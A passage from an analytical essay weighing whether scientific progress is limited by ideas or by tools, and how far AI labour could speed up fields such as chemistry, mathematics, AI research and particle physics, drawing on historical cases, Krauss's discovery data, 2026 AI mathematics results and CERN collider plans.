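- Nobody has a full model of how living things decode smells.
- Most synthesis still happens by hand.

Only the gap about smell is clearly a missing theory. The gap about chemical reactions involves both missing understanding and missing data, and Convergent Research's *Limited Understanding of the Chemical Reaction Space* includes an open dataset among its proposed solutions. The other five mostly need better techniques, instruments, software or automation.

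Convergent Research's method favours tools over ideas, so its results don't show that chemistry needs five or six tools for every idea. Convergent defines a capability as a tool, a technology or a dataset, so a chemist who lacks only a good idea has no way to record that need. It also drops projects that an ordinary university laboratory or company could manage, which removes most problems that one clever person could solve at a desk. According to Convergent's *A mission control for frontier technology*, its staff start with questions such as "What tool would unblock your entire field?" That wording prompts people to name a tool.

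Convergent Research also has an interest in the answer, since it has raised almost $400 million to build such things and is looking for more. None of this makes the individual gaps less real, and a chemist can check whether synthesis in her field is still manual. But the map can't show whether tools or ideas are scarcer in science as a whole.

A count across all 20 fields would mean even less, because the entries differ so much in kind and size. The capabilities include a repository of recipes and results for making materials, home tests for several infections at once, and cryosleep for journeys out of the solar system. A few don't fit the definition, such as new ways of funding research so that scientists spend less time raising money.

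A missing tool can also be software rather than a physical input. Marblestone and Gamick suspected that filling gaps in the infrastructure of mathematics would have wide benefits, and they identified the existing proof-checking language Lean as a useful platform. Developing such software is almost entirely work at a computer. In chemistry, simulation mainly needs software and computing power, and one of the proposed datasets would combine existing databases that are separate or behind paywalls. AI could do much of that work, though it would still need permission to use the data. Another proposed dataset would record the measured properties of millions of samples, which somebody has to make and measure. Cheap cognitive labour would therefore fill some of the gaps on the map quickly and barely affect others, and we can't tell which from whether the map calls something a tool.

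As employers, Marblestone and Gamick had worried that good scientists would refuse to join small engineering teams. They found that attracting talent was not an obstacle, although technology companies outbid them for some of the best-paid jobs. Management was harder because graduate schools rarely teach scientists to run large projects, and they now recommend executive coaches. Their experience comes from around a dozen small organisations that could pick their recruits, so it is weak evidence about whether a whole field has enough good people.

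They estimate that science lacks perhaps 100 to 200 foundational capabilities of a size that suits their model. At $20–50 million each, building them all would cost $2–10 billion. If the estimate is even roughly right, that sum is small compared with national research budgets, and finding the gaps and organising the teams is harder than paying for the work. But the count comes from what they call early road-mapping work, and new tools tend to reveal new gaps.

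### Which fields have usable numbers

None of these sources divides a field's payroll into thinking and hands-on work, which is the number that the formulas need most. What exists is patchy:

| Field | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Survey of professors' time, in one group with engineering | A separate figure for mathematicians |
| Physics and astronomy | Community rankings of proposed telescopes and accelerators | The value of more instrument time compared with more analysis |
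| Chemistry | A list of seven gaps | Any ranking of them, or an estimate of what filling one would add |
| Biomedicine | Expert estimates of how far AI could speed up each task | The share of spending that goes on each task |
| AI research | One researcher's guess about computing power | Estimates from more people, and for other inputs |

The missing numbers matter most in fields where thinking accounts for nearly all the spending. If thinking's share of a field's spending is 40% rather than 30%, the field's maximum speed-up with a fixed number of experiments rises only from 1.4 to 1.7 times. If the share is 95% rather than 85%, the maximum rises from about 7 to 20 times. A rough guess is therefore good enough for a laboratory science in which most of the money goes on physical work. Estimates for pure mathematics and software design, where Jones expects thinking to make up nearly all the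 tasks, require a much more exact figure for the small share that is not thinking.

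## Have past discoveries waited for ideas or for tools?

Budgets and surveys show what laboratories are short of today. Past discoveries provide another kind of evidence, because we can list what each one needed and identify which of those things came last. Historians and physicists have argued for decades over whether it was usually an idea or an instrument.

### Kuhn's case for ideas

Thomas Kuhn put ideas first in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Rees (2012), in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions at Fifty*, explains that Kuhn thought scientists' discoveries depend largely on the questions they ask, which depend partly on their philosophical commitments. Most of the time, scientists solve puzzles within a shared way of seeing their subject, which Kuhn called a paradigm. In a summary by the philosopher Ian Hacking, quoted in *Ian Hacking introduces Thomas Kuhn fifty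 years on* (2012), serious anomalies then lead to a crisis, which a new paradigm resolves.

One of Kuhn's cases is oxygen. In 1774 Joseph Priestley heated red oxide of mercury and collected a gas in which candles burned brightly. He came to think it was ordinary air with less phlogiston, the substance that burning things supposedly gave off. Antoine Lavoisier made the same gas, and by 1777 he had concluded that it was a distinct substance that burning things take up. Priestley had the gas first, so he had the apparatus to make it, but he lacked Lavoisier's theory of burning. Lavoisier's precise balances did help him, so even this case is not purely about ideas.

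### The case for instruments

The historian Derek de Solla Price argued that instruments often come out of craft work and then open up subjects that nobody had planned to study. One of his examples was Galileo's telescope. Dutch spectacle makers had telescopes by 1608. In January 1610 Galileo pointed a homemade one at Jupiter and saw four small "stars" that moved from night to night. According to Uzwyshyn's *Galileo's Telescope in the Era of AI*, he understood within a week that they were moons, and he published the discovery that March. No theory had predicted them. The German astronomer Simon Marius later said he had seen them at about the same time, as one would expect if only the telescope had been missing.

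In *Image and Logic* (1997), Peter Galison, a historian of physics at Harvard, argued that traditions of instrument building can continue undisturbed while theories change. One of his cases is the cloud chamber, which C. T. R. Wilson developed in the 1890s to make artificial clouds. A charged particle leaves a trail of droplets in the chamber, and physicists later used it to discover the positron in 1932 and the muon in 1937 (STFC, 2026). Theory had already pointed to the positron, but physicists had not expected the muon.

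The physicist Freeman Dyson brought the dispute to a wider audience. According to Scientific American's *Chemistry and Biology*, he argued in *Is Science Mostly Driven by Ideas or by Tools?* (2012) that tools drive scientific revolutions at least as much as ideas do. He had earlier counted about twenty tool-driven revolutions in 500 years and only seven driven by concepts. The count depends heavily on what one calls a revolution, and Dyson gave no rule for that. In a talk excerpted in Rickard's *Tool-driven Scientific Revolutions*, he also said that Kuhn's idea of a revolution rests on a single example, the quantum mechanics of the 1920s. That is unfair to Kuhn, who also wrote at length about Copernicus and Lavoisier.

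Dyson's favourite cases included the structure of DNA, which he credited to X-ray diffraction. Linus Pauling, perhaps the best structural chemist alive, proposed an incorrect structure early in 1953 without access to the newest X-ray photographs. Rosalind Franklin's group had taken those photographs in 1952 but hadn't yet built the right model. James Watson and Francis Crick, who had seen one of the photographs and knew some of her measurements, published the double helix in April 1953. They succeeded because they had better data than Pauling and a better model than Franklin.

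Dyson would probably have accepted this. *Kuhn and Galison* (2019) quotes him calling the disagreement largely one of emphasis and saying that Kuhn looked at science as a theorist who took the experimental data for granted. He makes the same point about Galison's study of Albert Einstein and Henri Poincaré in 1905, in a summary that Quotewise reprints. Both men knew the technology for synchronising distant clocks and the mathematics of electrodynamics, and neither kind of knowledge was enough alone.

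General relativity is a clearer case of a discovery that waited for an idea. Einstein started in 1907 from the thought that a person in free fall doesn't feel their own weight, and he had the final equations in November 1915. They explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Urbain Le Verrier had reported in 1859. Astronomers had therefore had a decisive piece of evidence for 56 years, and a better telescope would not have helped them explain it. Further confirmation then had to wait for instruments. Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, and physicists first detected them in 2015. The main limit on progress in a subject can change from ideas to instruments as soon as somebody has the idea.

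### Krauss's count of discoveries

Alexander Krauss, of the London School of Economics and the Spanish National Research Council, collected data on 761 major discoveries to try to settle this question. According to SuchScience's *Is the Scientific Method as Crucial as We Believe?*, 533 of them won Nobel Prizes between 1901 and 2022. He took the other 228 from leading textbooks and from sources such as "top 100" lists of great scientists, according to *Serendipity Revisited* (2026).

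In *Redefining the scientific method*, Krauss reports that 23% of the discoveries since 1900 involved no experiment and 6% no observation, but that all major discoveries required sophisticated methods or instruments. AcademicJobs, a careers site that summarises another of his papers, gives a breakdown for the Nobel discoveries:

- In 47%, the discoverers used a method or tool that somebody else had developed.
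- In 25%, they developed the tool themselves and then made the discovery with it.
- In 28%, the tool was the discovery.

According to the same summary, the average gap between a tool and the discovery it led to was 30 years in the 1800s. Of the discoveries made after 1975, 51% came within four years of the tool.

Krauss (2025), in *New scientific fields are triggered by powerful new methods*, also traced the origins of more than 350 scientific fields and found a new method or tool behind each. About a quarter of the fields, such as laser physics and X-ray crystallography, are themselves the new method. He concludes that how fast new fields open up depends mainly on how fast scientists create tools.

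### Does a tool's presence show that it was the constraint?

The sample favours tools. Alfred Nobel's will provides for a physics prize for a "discovery or invention" and a chemistry prize for a "discovery or improvement", so inventors of instruments can win for the instruments themselves. Theorists usually have to wait for experiments to confirm their work. Einstein's prize was for his law of the photoelectric effect, with no mention of relativity. There is no Nobel Prize for mathematics. The 228 extra discoveries correct some of this bias, since textbooks cover relativity, but those discoveries are famous too. Neither source includes instruments that worked well but led to little.

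The finding that every discovery used a sophisticated method is also weak evidence that the methods made the difference, because every discovery presumably needed a capable researcher and a good question as well. Stronger evidence would come from comparing the discoverers with people who had the same tool at the same time but didn't make the discovery. Such people must often have existed in the 47% of Nobel cases where the discoverers used somebody else's tool. Krauss does go beyond counting, and AcademicJobs mentions regressions and quasi-experimental designs. But his best models account for only about a quarter of the variation, although AcademicJobs says his models have strong predictive power.

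The time lags are more informative, but they only partly support Krauss's view. If a discovery comes within months of a new tool, as with Jupiter's moons, everything else it needed must already have been in place. If the tool has been around for 30 years, the field probably lacked something else, such as an idea, a second tool, or a researcher who knew about the first one. Some people think this was true of the gene-editing method CRISPR, which they say could have come years earlier. An average lag of 30 years in the 1800s is therefore evidence that tools alone were often not the constraint. The shorter lags since 1975 fit Krauss's view better. But new methods also appear much more often than they used to, so the newest one that a discovery relied on will tend to be recent even if the lack of it wasn't what held the discovery up.

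Research on cancer viruses is an example of work that waited for a tool. Peyton Rous found in the 1910s that a virus could cause cancer in chickens. According to *A century of life-changing discoveries*, biologists treated this as a curiosity until the 1950s, when new ways of growing cells in the laboratory let them study how a virus turns a normal cell into a cancer cell. Counting how many of the 761 discoveries began with an idea that stalled until a tool arrived would give much better evidence than the share that used a tool. *Predictable serendipity* (2026), another of Krauss's papers, takes a step towards such a test by treating lucky finds as discoveries that several researchers could have made once the tool existed.

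The biggest difficulty in using Krauss's work to judge the effect of cheap cognitive labour is what he counts as a tool. He includes statistical techniques, which opened more than ten fields, as did X-ray devices, microscopes and spectrometers each. But inventing a statistical technique is cognitive labour. So is inventing a kind of geometry, such as the nineteenth-century one Einstein needed. Even if Krauss is right that methods drive discovery, some methods need only thought and a computer, and AI could produce more of those directly. AI could also help design a new microscope, but building it would still take lenses, workshops and time. *Nature*'s reviewer of Krauss's *The Engine of Scientific Discovery* (2026) was hopeful even about instruments. The standfirst of *Why AI systems are most useful as designers of new scientific tools* (*Nature*, 2026) suggests that helping to design them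 might be AI's most important contribution to science.

### What happened when calculation became cheap

Arithmetic has become cheap in the past, although thinking in general has not. In his San Francisco talk, Jones says that the number of calculations a dollar buys has grown by a factor of about 10^17 in five decades. That looks too high, since doubling every two years for 50 years gives a factor of about 34 million, but even that would make arithmetic far cheaper.

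Economists benefited as much as anybody, since they spend much of their time analysing data. Yet economics did not speed up to match, as Jones's regression example showed. He points out that economists still often lack the right conceptual model, or a research design that would settle an important question.

The two formulas from earlier make different predictions about economics. Suppose that calculation made up 20% of the cost of economic research and then became 34 million times cheaper. Under the Cobb-Douglas form, economics should have become about 32 times as fast. With θ = −1, it should have become at most 1.6 times as fast, even with the savings spent on other tasks. If Jones is right that economists don't even seem to be learning ten times as fast, that is evidence against the Cobb-Douglas form. The evidence is weaker if calculation was a small part of the work. At 5% of the cost,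 the predictions are 2.4 and 1.1 times as fast, a difference too small to detect in the history of economics.

Jones admits that he doesn't know how to measure progress in economics. His comparison is also weakened by the possibility that the remaining questions have become harder. If economics would have slowed down without computers, a steady pace would hide a large benefit from them. Drug research is an extreme case, since its output per dollar fell while computing became vastly cheaper, and few people would attribute that fall to computers. The precedent is therefore good evidence that cheap calculation didn't transform economics, but weaker evidence about how much it helped.

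Particle physics, which Hall discusses in her comment on Jones, shows more clearly how new tools can leave people with new tasks. According to HSF Training's *History of HEP and ML*, Luis Alvarez's group at Berkeley built a $1.25 million detector and in 1955 bought an IBM 650 computer for $0.2 million to analyse the results. Cameras photographed the tracks that particles left in a bubble chamber. The computer could easily calculate a particle's motion from its track, which only takes a formula, but it couldn't find the tracks in the photographs. For the first 10 to 20 years people did that, most of them women, working at specially designed machines. The computer had helped to create their jobs, because there would have been little point in measuring so many photographs if nobody could do the calculations.

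Computers eventually learned to read the images too. Esquivel (2021), in *AI and particle physics*, traces neural networks in the field back to at least 1990. She reports that an image-recognition network improved the NOvA neutrino experiment as much as collecting 30% more data would have. At a steady rate of data collection, that is equivalent to cutting the running time by 23%, a large saving from software alone. But such networks typically give a best guess without the margin of error that physicists need. Esquivel's own experiment, for example, aims to measure the magnetism of the muon to within 140 parts per billion. Someone therefore has to work out how uncertain the network's guesses are.

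Other fields gained new tasks in the same way. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science* describes how automated DNA sequencing created demand for new skills and even a new discipline, bioinformatics. At the Large Hadron Collider, different multinational teams of physicists run separate detectors and check one another's observations.

If general AI follows this precedent, each field will gain roughly in proportion to how much effort its thinking used to take, and then another task will limit its progress. Scientists will also use part of the gain for work that used to be impractical, so they may end up asking different questions instead of answering the old ones much faster. Many of them will have jobs that don't exist yet.

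### Why general AI may not follow the precedent

Alvarez needed women to scan photographs because the IBM 650 could do only one part of the analysis. A general AI system might do the calculation, find the tracks, estimate the uncertainty and take on any new computer tasks that resulted. New tools would still create new tasks, but people would no longer do all of them. In Jones's model, AI's ability to do this wider range of tasks would make a large difference.

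The precedent fits specialised AI better. Jones notes that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and GNoME, which proposes new materials, each do one narrow job, much like statistical software. Language models, by contrast, can combine knowledge from distant fields, which people find increasingly hard. He cites work showing that the further researchers move from their previous subject, the less impact their papers and patents have, and that this penalty has grown since the 1970s. If a useful method goes unused outside one field for decades because researchers elsewhere haven't heard of it, a language model that draws on the literature of both fields could shorten the delay without any new instrument.

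Nobody needs to check a computer's arithmetic, but checking general AI's work will take up some of the time it saves. Jones warns that language models make mistakes that are hard to spot, especially for a user working outside their own field.

How much a field gains may also depend on what its scientists have already observed. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, treat AI as a better way of searching possible combinations, and they expect different returns in "data-rich biology" and "anomaly-sparse physics". Einstein had a known anomaly in Mercury's orbit to explain, but an equally good theorist in a field without an anomaly may have to wait until somebody builds an instrument that finds one.

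## What limits mathematics, software and AI research?

Mathematics already has thousands of open problems, so mathematicians don't have to wait for an instrument to detect an anomaly. Software development and much of AI research happen entirely on computers. These fields are therefore the best test of the effect of cheap cognitive labour on projects that need no laboratory, and mathematics produced a great deal of evidence during 2026.

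### Proposing and checking on the same machine

In the degree–diameter problem, mathematicians look for the largest network in which each point has at most a given number of links and can be reached from any other point within a given number of steps. One program can propose a network and another can count its links and steps exactly. If the network fails, the first program can immediately try a better one, so only computing speed limits the cycle time.

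A community of researchers keeps a table of the largest known networks for 126 combinations of links and steps. DeBardeleben counted 192 record replacements in the table's log for 2026 up to 7 October, spread over 80 of the combinations. The burst coincided with the arrival of AI-assisted search, but DeBardeleben warns that this doesn't establish the cause, and the log is incomplete for earlier years. More contributors or more computing power might also explain it. A new record doesn't prove that the network is the largest possible.

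AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, works in the same way. Language models rewrite programs, and an automatic evaluator scores them. The system found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications of single numbers instead of 49. According to DeBardeleben, this was the first improvement for this case in 56 years.

Most mathematicians, however, want a proof that something is always true, and no short program can score such a proof. Experts used to spend months or years checking a long one. Computers can now do much of this checking if someone writes the proof in a language such as Lean.

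### What a Lean certificate guarantees

A proof in Lean spells out every definition and every step. A small program at Lean's core accepts the proof only if each step follows from the axioms and results already proved. Authors can draw on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. The model took about 88 hours to find the solution and 17 hours to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

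Lean can confirm that an argument proves the claim written in the file, but not that this is the claim people care about. Suppose a file is meant to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but its author has accidentally defined "prime" to mean "odd". Lean would then accept a correct proof of a trivial fact. A person therefore has to read the final statement and the definitions behind it, and check that the proof adds no assumptions and leaves no step unfinished. This can be a small job. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) points out that the statement of one OpenAI result about prime numbers takes up nine lines and uses Mathlib's own definition of the main function.

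A certificate also doesn't guarantee that the paper published alongside it gives the same proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code for the Navier–Stokes result does not match the written proof, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. The theorem is probably true, but somebody who studied the paper to learn why may have studied an argument that Lean did not check.

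Formalising even a short proof can be a large job. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The written proof was 18 pages, but Epoch AI reports that the Lean version came to 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep result missing from the library. Once somebody adds such a result, later proofs can reuse it.

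The largest test so far came in November 2026. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function, which determine how the prime numbers are spaced, have real part 1/2. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof in 17 million lines of Lean that he had found with the company's model Claude. The organisations behind Lean and Mathlib certified both the statement and the proof about a day later, so checking was no longer the slow step. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they ran several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect argument.

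### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

The best evidence about the quantity of results is OpenAI's release of 6 October. OpenAI posed about 4,000 open problems to an unreleased model, then selected 372 families of related results and released them as 722 manuscripts. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the families and special cases for another 27%. The claimed full solutions amount to about 6% of the problems posed. We can't tell how impressive that is without knowing which problems the model failed on, and Andrew Sutherland of MIT has asked OpenAI to publish them.

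Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean formalisation, which leaves more than 200 without one. Sutherland expects most of the proofs to be correct or fixable but thinks some will contain errors, possibly serious ones. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew a manuscript with a sign error and two others that depended on it. It also revised 14 others. Reports differ over whether outside experts or OpenAI's own audit found the error.

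These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but that is only a minimum for the error rate, because mathematicians had read few of the others closely. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 that were close to his field. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), he found seven of them relevant and only one formally verified. He expects mathematicians to take some time to accept the results.

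The proofs were cheap to produce. OpenAI says that the average result took the equivalent of three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. If each failed attempt cost as much as a success, the total comes to between $1,100 and $11,000 per family of results. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* had put the cost of finding solutions to ten other open problems at about $2,000 in total.

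Computing power still matters for the hardest problems. OpenAI used as many as 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes. If all of them had worked for the full 88 hours, one agent would have needed a century to do the same amount of work. Running the agents in parallel made the search quick, but a university department could not easily have paid for it.

### Do more theorems mean more understanding?

Some of a theorem's benefits don't depend on anyone understanding its proof. Number theorists have proved many results by assuming the Riemann hypothesis. Once the hypothesis is proved, all of those results hold without the assumption. OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture similarly spared the number theorist Dongryul Kim some technical difficulties. But he doubts that anyone understands the proof, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which relays reporting by the Financial Times. In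 late November, nobody had finished checking the proof.

Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London argues that mathematics has always been about building and understanding structures as well as proving results, so mathematicians need to know why something is true. By that standard the Riemann proof is unfinished. Alpöge has not published a version that people can read, because the machine-generated draft runs to more than 250,000 pages. He admits he isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out and that his summary of them "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. He intends to learn the argument and write it up properly.

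The October manuscripts divided mathematicians. Michael Douglas of Harvard said they began a new era for mathematics and mathematical physics. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the writing AI slop and said he would probably have deleted it if a stranger had emailed it to him. Another mathematician found the solution to one of his favourite problems unintelligible, according to a colleague in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). The Association for Human Mathematics called the release a display of power, not scholarship, and asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. These opinions conflict less than they seem to, because a proof can be both important and badly written.

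Mathematicians have sometimes understood machine proofs quickly. After the unit-distance result in May, outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it, OpenAI reports. It probably helps that many machine proofs combine known ideas. In one result from OpenAI's model Astra, the key step joined ideas from papers of 2016 and 2019, Scientific American reports. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary" in a summary for other mathematicians. Jones expects language models to be good at this kind of combination.

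Still, people read no faster than before. One of the October manuscripts is a 199-page proof that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, which would have been a major advance on its own. Less than seven weeks later, Alpöge's proof showed that all the nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2. A specialist who set aside the autumn to study the October paper could have found it out of date before she finished.

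How much mathematics speeds up therefore depends on whether one counts the theorems that are proved or the theorems that people understand. A theorem might take two years to prove and another six months for specialists to digest, simplify and teach. If machines could prove it in an afternoon, computing power would be almost the only limit on how many theorems are proved. But the number that people understand would grow only about five times as fast as before, because specialists would still need the six months. AI could shorten those months by explaining proofs well, and OpenAI has promised better exposition in future releases.

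### Software

Software developers can also test their work within seconds, and a program's speed is easy to measure. This suits systems such as AlphaEvolve, which found changes that cut the time to train a language model by 1%. But a test covers only the behaviour somebody thought to specify. A program can pass every test and still be useless to the people it was written for, and its developers may not find out until those people try it.

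Institutions also add delays. DeBardeleben notes that they manage software as intellectual property, through release reviews, licences and controls on distribution. He suggests that scientific software may become so easy to produce that people treat it as disposable. A laboratory could then write an analysis program in an hour and wait much longer for permission to share it.

### In AI research the experiment is a training run

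AI researchers work at computers, but they can't tell by thought alone whether a new training method works. They have to train a model with it, which takes many chips and often a lot of time. If AI supplies many more researchers but no more chips, will research speed up, or will the researchers have to wait for chips?

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to answer this by estimating the elasticity of substitution between research labour and the computing power used for research. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations that each cover one firm in one year. They then examined how the firms changed their mix of staff and computing as the prices of the two changed.

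Their baseline model counts raw computing power. As this became much cheaper relative to wages, the firms bought so much more of it per employee that its share of their spending rose. The estimated elasticity of substitution between computing and labour is 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes.

In their alternative model, experiments are close in size to the firm's largest models. Those models grew so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each unit of computing got cheaper. The firms still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, as one would expect if experiments were essential. The estimated elasticity this time is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

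Suppose that labour and computing each start with half of the budget, and that cognitive labour then grows 100-fold while computing power stays fixed. Research effort rises about 35-fold if the elasticity is 2.58, but doesn't rise at all if it is zero.

The elasticity also affects whether there could be a software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve the research that produces better AI systems, and progress keeps accelerating without more chips. Whitfill and Wu consider this plausible if the elasticity is above 1. If it is below 1, an explosion would require each improvement to make the next one easier to find. They find that hard to believe, since human researchers could then set off an explosion by themselves.

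Their data can't show which model is right, mainly because the firms don't publish how much computing they use for research. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always one-third of what a firm used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments that a firm could run constant in their data, although testing the alternative model requires measuring that number. They acknowledge that this could make the estimate near zero badly wrong. The baseline model has better data behind it, but adding the size of training runs to the calculation completely changed the result, which should not have happened if the model were correct.

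Another weakness is that the staff numbers include people who don't do research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and similar sources. Wages, computing power and model size also changed together over the decade, so their effects are hard to separate with four firms. A laboratory could produce a much better estimate from its own records of experiments, especially if its supply of chips had changed suddenly for reasons unrelated to its research.

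Even if the alternative model is right, better reasoning might still help. Researchers often try an idea on a small model and extrapolate to a large one. If an experiment at a thousandth of full size gives a reliable answer, the same chips can run a thousand times as many experiments. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI is no better than people at this extrapolation. If it is better, better reasoning would increase the number of useful experiments researchers can run as well as the number of ideas they have to test.

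### How AI companies measure automation

AI companies self-report several figures about their research. OpenAI reports 3.1 agent workdays for each human workday, which measures how much agents work, not how much they achieve. It also reports faster code contributions and a record number of experiments per active experimenter, but DeBardeleben notes that growth in computing power may explain part of the rise in experiments.

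Anthropic divides its research and development on models into 378 categories, weights each by the staff time spent on it and rates how far AI has automated it. In September it said Claude had led 26% of this work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) points out that the company also publishes only the totals, so outsiders can't check how it rated any particular task.

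Neither figure translates directly into a speed-up. If the work that Claude led had taken no staff time and everything else had stayed the same, Amdahl's law would give a speed-up of about 1.35 times. If each of OpenAI's agent workdays were worth a human workday, its researchers would have 4.1 times as much cognitive labour as before. With fixed computing power and the same equal budget shares, research would go about 2.3 times as fast under Whitfill and Wu's baseline model and no faster under the alternative. The agents also run on chips that OpenAI could otherwise have used for experiments.

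Writing in late October, Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, found that there was still no agreed way to measure the automation of AI research. In 49% of his simulations, progress becomes self-sustaining with a fixed supply of chips. He stresses that this figure is not a probability, because he chose the ranges of inputs to span the published evidence. His model covers only the chips that run AI researchers and leaves out the possibility that their experiments run short of chips. Whitfill and Wu's two models differ on this point.

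## What limits physics and astronomy?

The limits on physics and astronomy differ by field. Particle physicists who want collisions at much higher energies may have to wait until the 2070s. Other physicists already have very precise measurements but no calculation accurate enough to compare them with. In astronomy, some telescopes have far too few observing hours to meet demand, and one new telescope produces more data than astronomers could ever look at.

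### Many theories, few collisions

In particle physics, a theory called the Standard Model describes the known particles and all the forces between them except gravity. It has passed almost every test, but it doesn't account for dark matter, the unseen material whose gravity holds galaxies together. Theorists have proposed many candidates for what dark matter is, and Amodei thinks the field is short of data rather than theories.

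Particle physicists also say they are short of data. Mark Thomson, who runs the European laboratory CERN, says in NDTV's *After Finding God Particle, CERN Eyes Universe's Biggest Mystery* that there are many models of dark matter, but that CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) has yet to detect any. Jochen Schieck, who heads a particle physics institute in Vienna, calls physicists victims of their own success in testing the Standard Model, according to News.at's *CERN-Chef Thomson*, and thinks they need more exact measurements to get beyond it. Thomson is asking governments to pay for a new collider, so he has a reason to stress the shortage of data. But the last new elementary particle to be found was the Higgs boson in 2012, 48 years after theorists predicted it.

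One could object that physicists have many theories but few good ones. Before the LHC opened, they knew it would find either the Higgs boson or something else that did the same job, because without either one their equations gave probabilities above 100% at high energies. They have no such argument about the energy at which the next particle should appear. A theorist or an AI system that found such an argument could tell CERN how big a collider to build. CERN would still have to build it to test the argument.

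### The next colliders

CERN switched off the LHC on 29 June 2026 (Nikhef, *CERN bids farewell to the LHC and enters Long Shutdown 3*, 2026) and is replacing more than 1.2 kilometres of the 27-kilometre ring. The upgraded machine, the high-luminosity LHC, will produce many more collisions at about the same energy. CERN plans to start it in June 2030. Zerlauth (2025), of CERN, puts the budget at about $1.5 billion, more than 80% of which had been committed by 2025.

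CERN expects that by 2041 it will have collected about ten times as much data from the LHC as it originally planned. Random errors shrink with the square root of the amount of data, so ten times as much data makes a measurement only about 3.2 times as precise.

In May 2026 CERN's council chose the Future Circular Collider (FCC) as its preferred next project. It would run two machines, one after the other, in a 91-kilometre tunnel.

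| Machine | Collides | Cost | Takes data |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-luminosity LHC | Protons, at about the LHC's present energy | About $1.5 billion | 2030 to 2041 |
| FCC, first machine | Electrons and positrons, at much lower energy but with cleaner results | 15.3 billion Swiss francs (about $19 billion) | From the mid or late 2040s, if approved |
| FCC, second machine | Protons, at about seven times the LHC's energy | Not part of the coming decision | Not before the 2070s |

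CERN plans to decide on the first machine by 2028. In September, Thomson said he was still about six billion francs short and hoped the European Union would provide half. The EU's draft budget for 2028–2034 includes €3 billion for the collider, according to a conference summary from China's Institute of High Energy Physics (IHEP, 2026). Private donors have pledged about $1 billion. Germany, CERN's largest national contributor, has doubted whether the project is affordable, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *CERN* (2026), which cites a Financial Times interview from late October.

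A cleverer design would not help much. A feasibility study found no technical barriers, and Physics Today's *If CERN can come up with the requisite billions* (2026) reports that digging the tunnel accounts for slightly more than a third of the cost. Halving the number of collision points, cutting the power of the accelerating system by 40% and giving up the study of top quarks would together save only about 15%. Even with immediate funding, construction would start in the early 2030s and take more than a decade. So for the next 20 years, particle physicists will mostly have to learn more from the LHC's collisions.

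### How much better analysis is worth

They can learn quite a lot more. Only about one proton collision in a billion at the LHC produces a Higgs boson, and other collisions can leave very similar debris. Physicists call the events they are looking for the signal and the lookalikes the background. If they expect *B* background events, the actual number will vary by about √*B* through chance alone. An extra *S* signal events will therefore stand out with a significance of roughly

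*S* / √*B*.

Particle physicists usually claim a discovery when the significance reaches five. Suppose an experiment has 200 signal events and 10,000 background events, which gives a significance of two. The table compares three ways to improve it. The last column allows for a possible 1% error in the background estimate.

| | Signal | Background | Significance | Significance if the background estimate may be 1% off |
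|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original analysis | 200 | 10,000 | 2 | 1.4 |
| Four times the data | 800 | 40,000 | 4 | 1.8 |
| Same data, twice the signal kept | 400 | 10,000 | 4 | 2.8 |
| Same data, a quarter of the background | 200 | 2,500 | 4 | 3.6 |

If the background estimate is perfect, an analysis that keeps twice as much signal is worth as much as running the collider four times as long. If the estimate is imperfect, better analysis is worth even more running time, because a 1% error in the background grows in proportion to the data, while random errors grow more slowly.

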